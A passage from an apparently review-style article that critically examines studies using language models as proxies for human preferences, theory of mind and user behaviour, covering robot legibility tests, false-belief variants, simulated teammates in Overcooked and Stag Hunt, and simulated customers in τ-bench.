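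The bigger problem is that the expert list comes from a method that uses no human data. Verma and colleagues took it from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, whose method, like Behavior Shaping, attaches random weights to events in the game, in this case to create simulated partners with varied tastes. In the kitchens that have only onions, the weight on delivering a soup was always either 0 or −10. (The game's own reward for a finished order was a separate term, which could also be switched off.) The list is an inventory of things that a player might like, dislike or not care about. A model that reproduces it has described the game correctly, but this is little evidence of what people want to do in it.

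### What 17 participants made of GPT-4's list

The user study gets closer to real preferences. Its 17 participants, whose experience of Overcooked varied, read the same description of the game that the models received, watched one-minute videos of agents playing it and wrote their own lists of sub-tasks. They then saw their own list next to GPT-4's, which the researchers attributed to an unknown source. On a five-point scale, they rated how well the two lists aligned and how strongly they believed a person had written GPT-4's. The averages were 3.8 (±0.7) for alignment and 3.5 (±1.3) for human authorship.

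If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for alignment is about 3.4 to 4.2, so on the whole participants did see a resemblance. The interval for authorship is about 2.8 to 4.2, which includes the neutral midpoint. Verma and colleagues also found no consensus on authorship, and suggest that GPT-4's list looked suspicious because it was longer and better organised than what people usually wrote.

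The alignment rating is hard to interpret because participants never rated a list that another person had written. Making onion soup involves only so many steps, so almost any competent list will include onions, a pot, a dish and a delivery. GPT-4's 3.8 would match the human-human ceiling if participants had also given each other's lists 3.8, but would fall well short if they had given them 4.5. The researchers could easily have tested this with the 17 human lists they already had, rewriting them in GPT-4's style so that length and polish didn't affect the ratings.

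The comparison with participants' lists, on which GPT-4 scored seven out of seven, is much too lenient. An item counts if even one participant wrote something similar. If each of $n$ participants independently lists an item with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 17$, this is $1 - 0.9^{17}$, or about 0.83. So an item that only one person in ten lists would probably still count as a match. A list of seven such items would average 5.8 matches and, if the items are independent, get a perfect score 28% of the time. If one person in five lists each item, the chance of a perfect score rises to 85%. The measure also becomes easier to satisfy as the number of participants grows. With 100 participants, an item that only one person in 20 lists would match 99% of the time.

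The results show signs of this leniency. The much weaker text-davinci-001 also scored seven out of seven. GPT-4's list included "chopping onions", although the game as described has no chopping. That item could count only if a participant also listed chopping or the researchers matched items loosely. It is quite possible that a participant listed it, since only 53% of participants wrote lists in which everything was feasible. A better measure would be the share of participants who listed each of the model's items, and the number of popular items the model left out.

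Verma and colleagues conclude that a language model can be a proxy for human preferences but not a substitute for them. GPT-4 produced several of the expected sub-tasks but missed others, and the models sometimes gave bad reasons for correct answers. They also expected any such model to be limited, because preferences are individual, change over time and are sometimes unknown even to the people who have them. They write that the model can at best supply preferences that people generally have, which would leave the person with fewer questions to answer. This position is reasonable, but their further claim that real people agree the model is good enough for choosing sub-tasks is stronger than the alignment ratings can support. They also tested only one wording of each question, a limitation that Verma and colleagues addressed in 2024 by testing altered prompts.

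### Newer models and household robots

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSocialBench*, collected answers to preference questions from both people and current models. They wrote 210 scenarios about a companion robot in the home. Each offers a choice among several behaviours, such as comforting someone, staying quietly nearby or going to recharge. A hundred people marked which behaviours were appropriate and which were inappropriate, and picked the one they most preferred. Seven models answered the same questions while playing 16 personalities.

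A vote among GPT-5.6 Sol's 16 personalities matched people's first choices best. The winning behaviour was a given person's first choice 41% of the time, compared with 10% for choosing at random and 15% for always favouring the behaviours that were most popular in other scenarios.

GPT-5.6 Sol's vote matched 41% of individual choices, about 84% of the most that any predictor giving everyone the same answer could match on this data. That maximum, reached by always picking the most popular answer to each scenario, was only 49% because people disagreed a great deal. People weren't very consistent with themselves either. Each form repeated one scenario, and 43 participants made the same first choice both times while 56 made a different one. Xu and colleagues caution that a single repeat can't distinguish inattention from a real change of mind.

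When the vote didn't pick someone's first choice, it often picked something they would have accepted. In 12% of cases, it picked a behaviour the person had marked as inappropriate, compared with 37% for random choice. In one scenario, the robot is low on battery and has a task coming up in about 25 minutes. Of 17 people, 12 thought it would be appropriate for the robot to keep someone quiet company, but only one preferred this, and most wanted it to recharge. So a proxy may be good enough to keep a robot from annoying people even when it can't predict what each of them would like best.

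*InterSocialBench* doesn't test for leaks, because its participants and models read the same descriptions. Zhang's scenes test for them but don't measure preferences. The question about the Fetch robot involves both leaks and preferences, so a proper test would need observers who don't know why the robot tucks its arms.

When the person is available for a few minutes, a designer can instead ask them directly and use the model only to turn their answers into rules. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), 24 participants looked at five images and described in their own words how fast a robot should move there, how much distance it should keep and whether it should take a short or a long route. GPT-4o and Mistral Large turned these descriptions into rules for different situations. Participants rated both models' rules favourably, but they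 judged only the text and didn't see a robot follow the rules.

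## Whether the answers survive changes to the question

A language model can correctly answer a question about what someone believes without working out what that person knows. In a typical false-belief test, Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is out, and the question is where he thinks it is. Psychologists have published variants of this story since 1983, so a model's training data probably includes many of them, along with the answers. The model could pass just by learning that in stories like this the character expects to find the object in its old place. Verma and colleagues' 2023 robot scenarios have a similar weakness, because they came from published papers that may also be in the training data.

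Researchers can check for this by changing the story. In another classic test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and so expects chocolate. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed many tests in their original form but failed to recognise that changes like this one altered what the person believed.

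### Four kinds of robot behaviour

Verma and colleagues applied the idea to robots in a 2024 study. They wrote prompts about 20 situations, covering four kinds of behaviour in each of five settings. The settings are the Fetch robot, a rover crossing a grid with blockades, a grid in which a designer places obstacles to shape the robot's path, a search-and-rescue building and a shipping port. A hundred people, 20 per setting, read the same descriptions as the models.

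| Behaviour | Meaning | Fetch example | Expected answer given, Fetch | Expected answer given, average of five settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | Matches what an observer who knows the goal expects | Tucks its arms and crouches before moving a block (expected answer: not explicable) | 30% | 44% |
| Legible | Narrows down which goal the robot has | Has two possible destinations, picks up the block and steps left | 90% | 80% |
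| Predictable | Narrows down how the robot will reach a known goal | Has one destination and two routes to it, picks up the block and steps left | 80% | 83% |
| Obfuscatory | Keeps several goals plausible, to hide the real one among decoys | Has two possible destinations and walks forward, staying equally far from both | 80% | 75% |

Legibility and obfuscation are opposites, and both can be described using the set $G$ of goals that fit what the robot has done so far. A fully legible plan leaves only one goal in $G$ ($|G| = 1$), while an obfuscatory plan keeps at least $k$ goals in $G$ ($|G| \geq k$), for some chosen $k \geq 2$.

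Verma and colleagues conclude that lay people can answer these questions correctly. That holds for three of the behaviours, but in three of the five settings most people disagreed with the expected answer on explicability. In Fetch, the most extreme case, only six of 20 participants found the tucking and crouching inexplicable. GPT-4's 2023 answer about Fetch, which Verma and colleagues marked as right, would therefore have differed from most of these participants' answers. The sample is small, though, and the 2024 prompt left out the earlier hint that the need to tuck isn't obvious. When the next question presupposed that the plan was inexplicable, 85% picked the tucking as the reason. Participants could apparently see what might look odd about the plan, but most didn't find it odd enough to call inexplicable.

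GPT-4 gave the expected answer more often than GPT-3.5-turbo for every behaviour except predictability, where the two tied. Verma and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If each answer counts as either right or wrong, this gap is the difference between the two shares of right answers. It was 0.04 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.30 between GPT-4 and the answer key. They took this as evidence that GPT-4's answers align better with people's than with the key.

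The paper's thresholds for a significant gap were 0.294 at the 5% level and 0.356 at the 1% level, so the gap from the key is significant at 5% but not at 1%. The paper has these the wrong way round. The thresholds are also meant for comparing one sample of 20 with a fixed distribution. For two samples of 20, the 5% threshold is about 0.43, so the test could miss a difference as large as 95% against 55%. Finding no significant difference with so little data doesn't show that GPT-4 and people are equivalent.

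The test also doesn't measure whether GPT-4 and people got the same situations right. If GPT-4 were right on one half of the situations and people on the other half, the gap would be zero even though they never agreed. When a robot consults a proxy about a particular plan, the proxy needs to agree with people about that plan.

People did broadly agree with GPT-4's written explanations, rating them between 3.47 and 4.23 out of 5 on average for the four behaviours. In the lowest-rated explanation, at 2.4, GPT-4 called the crouching Fetch robot's plan inexplicable because of how the robot picked up the block, and didn't mention the tucking.

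### A label, a blocked view and ten repeats

Verma and colleagues then tried to make these results fail, as the legibility prompt for Fetch illustrates. Fetch is next to a block and has to take it to a location on its left or one on its right. It picks up the block and takes one step left. The question is whether the observer would find this legible, and the expected answer is yes.

In one altered version, the robot wears a label that reads "Not a Legible Agent". The researchers worded this addition so that it should not affect the answer, but GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four behaviours. This is a harsher test than adding an irrelevant remark about the weather, because the label suggests a wrong answer to the question that follows.

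Another version adds the sentence "The human observer can not see the robot acting in the environment" and offers "Can't say" as a third option, which is now the correct answer. GPT-4 got one of the 20 situations right. Random guessing would get six or seven, so GPT-4's errors were systematic. It kept answering as if the observer could see the robot.

The wording of the question may explain some of this. The prompt still describes the plan, and the question is whether "you", the observer, would find "such a partial plan" legible, which a reader could reasonably take to mean "if you saw it". In the setting with the designer's grid, the question is about where the obstacles are, which an observer can judge without seeing the robot move. "Can't say" is therefore doubtful as the correct answer to those four situations. Even without them, GPT-4 missed at least 15 of the other 16.

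The researchers also asked each question ten times to see whether the answer stayed the same. GPT-4 kept switching between yes and no, and GPT-3.5-turbo often gave irrelevant answers. They ran this at several settings of the *temperature* $\tau$, which controls how random the output is, but their main result uses the maximum of 2. A model gives each possible next word $i$ a score $z_i$ and picks it with probability

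$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Raising the temperature $\tau$ from 1 to 2 replaces the odds between any two words with their square root. If a model's odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" are 99 to 1 at $\tau = 1$, they fall to about 10 to 1 at $\tau = 2$, and the chance of at least one "no" in ten tries rises from 10% to 62%. Irrelevant words also become much more likely. Few designers would run a proxy at this temperature, so the result is weak evidence about normal use.

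Switching answers is also not always a fault in a proxy. People split 14 to 6 on whether the crouching robot was explicable. A model whose repeated answers split in the same proportion would represent that group better than one that always gave the same answer.

### Whether people would pass

Verma and colleagues argue that these changes wouldn't affect a person, but they tested this on only one of the 20 situations. Twenty new participants watched a video of a real Fetch robot picking up a block and stepping left. In the ordinary version, 90% called this legible. When the robot had a label on its head in print too small to read, 85% did. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "Can't say" and the rest chose "No". With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval for that 75% runs from about 53% to 89%.

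The video test was also easier for the participants than the text test was for GPT-4. The blurring kept participants from seeing the robot, so they could report their own uncertainty. GPT-4's prompt described the plan in full, yet it had to answer for someone who couldn't see it. The comparison was fairer for the vision version of GPT-4, which received frames from the same video. It passed the label test but never gave the correct answer in four attempts on the blurred video. In three of them, it called the plan legible while also reporting that it couldn't clearly see the robot.

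A much larger study gives reason to doubt that people are unaffected by such changes. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that people and models alike were nearly perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. The GPT models did badly on versions with alterations such as transparent containers, but the 757 people in this part of the study also failed half of the alterations. A model that fails the same alterations as people might be a better proxy than one that passes them all.

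Researchers also disagree about how much a few failures prove. Verma and colleagues note that earlier work treated a single wrong answer on an altered story as enough to dismiss the ability. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a reply to Ullman from Michal Kosinski, whose tests Ullman had altered. Kosinski objects that a handful of failures can't establish how often a model fails. One systematic failure is a serious objection to the claim that a model reasons about minds as people do, but when the model is used as a proxy, its error rate matters more. That rate has to be measured on situations the robot will actually meet, and the 20 altered prompts aren't a sample of those.

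### What newer models still get wrong

The models that succeeded GPT-4 can now handle most of Ullman's alterations. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles, since the originals may have been in newer models' training data. They tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering, and also tested one of these, Claude, with reasoning switched off. A correct answer with correct reasoning earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

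| Model | Five other alterations (out of 10) | Transparent container (out of 2) | Object on top, not inside (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining failures all involve objects in plain view. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin then moves the flower onto a suitcase, where Adu would see it when walking back in. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

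De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Claude's reasoning fits at least as well with the explanation that it matched the new story to a familiar one and gave the familiar answer. The researchers didn't test the new stories on people, who might also answer that Adu would check the chest first. The mistakes are still worrying in a proxy used by a robot. A person standing next to a robot can see much of what it moves, so a proxy that assumes otherwise will wrongly predict that the person will be surprised.

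Some reasoning models make a similar mistake on a larger scale in older benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. The benchmark mixes stories where a character's belief is false and others where it is true.

| Model | Correct, false belief | Correct, true belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
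| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini went from handling the two kinds of story about equally well to assuming in most cases that the character was mistaken. Its average score didn't change. On a test with only false beliefs, it would have looked nearly perfect. These models are now old, but testing only one kind of case is still risky.

The evidence that long reasoning is harmful in general is weaker. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested OpenAI's o3 on stories with up to four levels of nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes. Its accuracy fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest, and they conclude that long reasoning backfires on such tasks. But they capped most models' output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters, and DeepSeek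 R1's errors were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Some of these models may have reached the limit before they could answer.

More recent models still have trouble with layered beliefs. In *CoMMET* (2026), a test that combines pictures and text, Gemini 3.1 Pro made mistakes when asked to explain why a character was surprised by what his mother thought he wanted. Models did nearly perfectly on the test's simpler tasks.

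A model can also answer correctly without acting on the answer, which matters when it takes a person's place in an interaction. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeated game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Playing the employee, GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round when the prompt asked only for its move. When the prompt first asked it to predict the employer's move, it averaged 27.8, which was not significantly different from people's average. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 without being asked for a prediction. Better play doesn't prove better predictions, however, since Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with the prediction step even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

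Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models with a game designed to require belief tracking. Characters move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room. A player can pay half a point to tell a teammate what a container holds, which is worth doing only if the teammate has it wrong. When they had to act without writing out any reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched the ten human players at tracking what others knew. Irrelevant extra events made little consistent difference to these newer models, but extra changes in what a character knew lowered their accuracy. A model that tracks beliefs should show this pattern, and a model that reacts to surface details should not. (With reasoning switched on, irrelevant events did sometimes lead models astray.)

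One weakness remained in every model that answered without reasoning. When the story put "you" outside the room while others might have moved the object, the models didn't recognise that their own knowledge might be out of date. Several recent models reached human level on these stories when they could reason first. Verma and colleagues' blocked-view prompts are much like these stories in that they address the model as the observer, say that the observer can't see, and allow only a one-word answer. A current reasoning model might therefore do far better than GPT-4's one out of 20, but none of these newer studies reran the robot situations.

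## Language models as simulated teammates and users

When a model plays a teammate or user, rather than answering a single preference question, each move or message it produces affects what happens next. Small departures from human behaviour can therefore add up and lead to situations that a real person would never have reached.

### How a model plays the person

The prompt for a simulated user contains a goal, often a persona, and the conversation so far. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt for conversations about coding and writing. It includes the goal and a reminder that users make typos and "tend to be lazy because typing requires effort", and it instructs the model to spread its information over several turns without exaggerating any of these behaviors. The model writes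 a message, an assistant replies, and both messages go into the prompt before the model writes the next one. Once the model has reached its goal, it outputs a stop signal instead.

Mehri and colleagues leave out the persona, but other simulators use detailed ones. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated user nine attributes, including age, occupation, personality and spending habits. One user might be a patient 55-year-old school counsellor who likes home-cooked meals and saves for retirement. In a game, the prompt describes the rules and the current position, and the model outputs a move.

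A *role-played simulator* is a general-purpose model with a prompt like this. It is easy to set up, but its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant, which may not prepare it well to play someone who wants help. A *fine-tuned simulator* is trained further on messages from real people. Its developers take a real conversation, cut it off before one of the person's messages, and adjust the model to make that message more probable. UserLM-8b, for example, was trained on WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. A fine-tuned simulator requires human data and will resemble the people who supplied it.

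### Hunting a stag with a language model

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, wanted a stand-in for human teammates, whose strategies an AI agent can't inspect. They ran three experiments with open-weight models on the Stag Hunt, a standard game theory problem in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Their version has one stag and two hares on a five-by-five grid. Catching the stag earns each hunter 5 points, catching a hare earns 1, and going after the stag alone earns nothing. (The paper's payoff table gives the single point to the hunter who chased the stag alone, which must be a misprint because it would make the stag risk-free.)

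In the first, the prompt gave the distances from each hunter to the stag and to the nearest hare, and asked for a one-word choice of target. The 15 positions came from an earlier study in which 30 people with little knowledge of game theory and two experts had made the same choices. Justus and Baber compared everyone with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

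$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

| | Same choice as the experts | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 120 of 150 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 119 of 150 | 0.58 |
| Human participants | 79 of 150 | 0.07 |

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, output "Stag" most of the time and did much worse than the other two.

Justus and Baber conclude that the larger models are credible proxies. They may be for experts, but a model that agrees with the experts can't be much like the ordinary participants, who agreed with the experts hardly more often than chance. If the model's disagreements with the experts were independent of the participants', Llama 3.1 70B would match a participant's choice about 52% of the time ($0.80 \times 0.53 + 0.20 \times 0.47$), only slightly more often than a coin flip would. The paper lists a direct comparison with human participants as future work. That comparison would also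 need the human-human ceiling for these 15 positions.

The second experiment added one sentence to the prompt, such as "You are risk averse." In the paper's example, this changed the answer from stag to hare. To summarise each model's 15 choices, Justus and Baber used a risk index:

$$\phi = \frac{N_{\text{hare}} - N_{\text{stag}}}{15}$$

The researchers count scores above 0.2 as risk-averse and scores below −0.2 as risk-seeking. Both large models moved in the expected direction. The researchers take this as a way to reproduce the variety among people, some of whom play safe while others cooperate. However, the index ignores which positions produced which choice, so a model and a person can have the same score yet disagree on most of the grids. It is also noisy, since someone who chose by flipping a coin would be classified as risk-averse or risk-seeking 30% of the time.

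In the third experiment, ten people each played nine rounds as the blue hunter, with a purple hunter that followed a script. The models then played the blue hunter, receiving the position before every step and answering with a direction or "stay". Justus and Baber plotted some of the human and model routes side by side and judged them similar, but they report no measure of similarity. On such a small grid, any two players who want the same animal will take much the same route, so a simple program that always headed for the stag would probably look similar to the human players too.

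### Overcooked partners with personalities

More recent work uses models with personas as test partners for other AI agents. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) trained Overcooked agents with a method called IBTS and tested them with GPT-5-mini as the partner. They gave GPT-5-mini an agreeable personality meant to produce helpful handovers, an extraverted one meant to produce assertive starts, or a neurotic one meant to produce cautious waiting. IBTS scored an average of 186.9 with these partners across three kitchens and two team sizes. GAMMA, one of the agents that lost to PIP in Burrito, averaged 158.6, and MEP, an older method that trains an agent with a varied population of simulated partners, averaged 133.7.

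Sheng and Paleja then had 30 people play with the three agents, ten of them alone with an agent and the rest in pairs. The purpose was to test the agents, not to find out whether GPT-5-mini plays like a person, but the results bear on that too. Pipeline is a kitchen in which ingredients pass through a long chain of steps. In its two-player version, IBTS led MEP by very different amounts depending on the partner:

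| Partner | Lead of IBTS over MEP |
|---|---|
| Learned game-playing agents | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini with personalities | 106.8% |
| People | 15.9% |

The language model partners picked the right winner but exaggerated its lead more than sixfold. The ordinary learned agents, which had no personalities, came very close. This is a single kitchen with ten human participants, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. GPT-5-mini also favoured GAMMA over MEP on average, while people scored higher with MEP in both of the settings where IBTS had a statistically significant lead. (Sheng and Paleja didn't test that difference.)

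*CollabBench* (2026) builds such partners in a more elaborate way. It sets each of the Big Five personality traits to low, medium or high. Several language models given these personalities play cooperative games, and another model turns clusters of similar play into profiles that link traits to habits. With these partners, agents took 9.3% more steps to finish household tasks and scored 23.1% lower in a version of Overcooked than with standard partners.

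The developers filter the profiles with a model judge, which penalises a player whose reasoning doesn't fit its personality or whose actions don't fit its reasoning, and then have experts verify them. This filter tests for consistency, so an anxious player that sends worried messages at every step would pass even if anxious people go quiet. The profiles also cover every combination of traits regardless of how common each one is among the people who will use the system, so an average over the profiles isn't an average over users.

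### The simulated customer in τ-bench

Customer service is easier to check because each task has a right answer. In τ-bench, the simulated customer has written instructions for each task. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If there is no clicky, full-size keyboard with coloured backlighting, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent doesn't see these instructions. It has a rulebook and tools for looking up and changing orders, and has to learn everything else by talking to the customer.

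When the conversation ends, a program compares the store's database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any information the task requires. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

The pass rate depends on both the agent and whoever plays the customer, even though no human or model judgement enters the score. If the customer forgets to mention the fallback for the keyboard, the agent may make the wrong exchange and fail.

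In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran every retail task three times with each of four models as the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Tasks passed by the same agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

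If two developers tested their agents with different simulators, a gap of nearly nine points could easily decide which agent looks better. Seshadri and colleagues note that Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable simulated customer, or that its training data may have included the tasks.

### Real people as customers

They then recruited around 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. Each did four tasks from a set of 18, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%. With American participants the agent passed 45.2%, which looks close. But the average hides errors in opposite directions, so Seshadri and colleagues also computed a calibration error:

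$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. The measure was 15.1 percentage points for the American participants. The agent never passed the hardest tasks with simulated customers, but it passed them 30.8% of the time with people. Its success rate on tasks that it passed 60% of the time in simulation was only 39.0% with people.

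Chance probably explains part of the first of these gaps, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs. A task that the agent passes one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five runs and landing in the 0% group. Repeating the simulation would therefore probably have raised that group's success rate, even without human users. It would also have lowered the success rate of tasks that the agent passed every time. This effect doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The average for retail tasks was 68%, so repeating the simulation would tend to raise the success rate of the 60% tasks slightly. However, each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task can change the result considerably.

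Comparisons between groups of participants are safer because every group faced the same 18 tasks and the same simulated results. These are the figures for people aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

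Across all ages, the agent passed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education and experience with AI, and it was widest among people over 55, at 19 percentage points. The calibration error was 11.7 for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers, so a developer who relied on simulated customers would get a less accurate picture of how the agent performs with AAVE speakers, the group it served worse.

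Dialect may not be the cause, because the study can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between the groups. The first group were all White, the second were all Black, and people reported their own dialect.

The simulation was a poor guide to the Indian participants for a different reason. It was wrong about which tasks would go well. The agent did nearly as well with them as with speakers of Standard American English, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. A check that compared only overall success rates would have missed this error.

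Describing the customer more specifically in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the model's calibration error. Giving the customer an Indian name and saying they came from Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. The equivalent change for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points, and for Nigeria it made almost no difference. An instruction to be less polite reduced the error for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it slightly for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. The same instruction also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. Seshadri and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt, but with five runs per task, some tasks would have changed level even without the instruction.

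The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 49% and the customer alone in 40%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24% and the customer in 62%. Real participants misunderstood things or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might miss how badly it copes with a confused customer.

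Even so, these participants were acting as customers from written instructions. In one scenario, they had just won the lottery and wanted to upgrade everything they had ordered. A real customer who wants a particular keyboard is less likely to forget what to do if it's out of stock, so the 62% may overstate how often real customers cause a failure.

### Twenty-four simulators and the people they imitate

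Mehri and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from conversations that people had for their own reasons. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, had GPT-4o summarise what each person wanted, and gave these goals to 24 simulators, of which 22 were role-played and two were fine-tuned.

To compare the simulators with people, they first had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each conversation, without mentioning the topic, under six headings such as how the user makes requests, gives background and reacts to answers. A second model turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar behaviour, and a clustering program sorted these lists into 500 groups. The shares of real conversations across the groups form a distribution $P$, and the shares of simulated ones form $Q$.

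The distance between the two can be measured in either direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

This is large when people often do things that the simulator rarely does. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a measure that is large when the simulator often does things that people rarely do. The Jensen-Shannon divergence combines the two by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

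$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel M)$$

With natural logarithms, Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. If half of real users were terse and half chatty, a simulator that was chatty nine times in ten would score 0.10.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
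| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion (fine-tuned) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (fine-tuned) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Every simulator differed from people much more than people differed from one another. A simple classifier could tell real users' descriptions from simulated ones at least 91% of the time for every simulator. The groups seem meaningful, because when 15 annotators saw three descriptions, two from the same group, they picked the odd one out 87% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

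The two fine-tuned simulators have only 8 billion parameters each but performed about as well as the best proprietary models. UserLM-8b was the closest to people on writing tasks, but it was trained on WildChat and so may have seen some of the test conversations. Fine-tuning helped most with communication style. In coding conversations, UserLM-8b scored 0.356 on style and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.550, where lower is closer to people, although Gemini was closer in what it asked for. Training a model to be an assistant may also make it worse at simulating users. One small Qwen model was closer to people before that training than after it, but Mehri and colleagues tested only one such pair.

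For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, they looked at which groups contained a balance of real and simulated users and which contained mostly one or the other:

- It captured the back-and-forth of solving a problem, such as asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposal and pointing out errors.
- It missed terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders.
- It invented enthusiasm, with too much gratitude and too many greetings and goodbyes.

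Many of the simulators behaved alike. The divergence between two simulators was below 0.10 in 30% of the pairings, far less than between any simulator and people. Agreement among several role-played simulators is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them. Mixing two simulators that behaved differently helped a little. Drawing each conversation at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced the coding figure to 0.226.

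Some of the gap comes from the comparison rather than the simulators. The real users talked to ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to a newer Qwen model, and a user's behaviour depends partly on the assistant's. For example, someone whose assistant keeps making mistakes has less reason to say thank you. GPT-4o's summaries also left out things that the original users knew. WildChat's users probably aren't typical of the public, because they used it through a website for AI developers.

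### Thanks, promises and long messages

Wang and colleagues also found that simulated users show more goodwill than people do, in this case in conversations about everyday planning. They collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people talked to assistants about trips, recipes, presents and learning a new skill, and compared them with 1,856 simulated conversations on the same subjects.

| | Simulated users | People |
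|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Gave no feedback | 0.3% | 71.7% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Were polite rather than neutral or rude | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Average tokens per message | 178 | 37 |
| Average number of turns | 3.8 | 4.4 |

GPT-4o assigned the labels for the measures in the first four rows, and these labels matched a manual check at least 97% of the time.

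The most consistent finding across these studies is that simulated users are too polite. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, 39% of simulated customers' messages contained words like "please" or "thank you", compared with 20% of people's. Mehri and colleagues' simulated users were also too polite, even though the prompt described them as lazy. Findings on message length are less consistent. Wang and colleagues' simulated users wrote almost five times as much as people, but in τ-bench, simulated users and people wrote messages of about the same length. Verbosity may therefore depend on the prompt and the task more than politeness does, and may be easier to fix.

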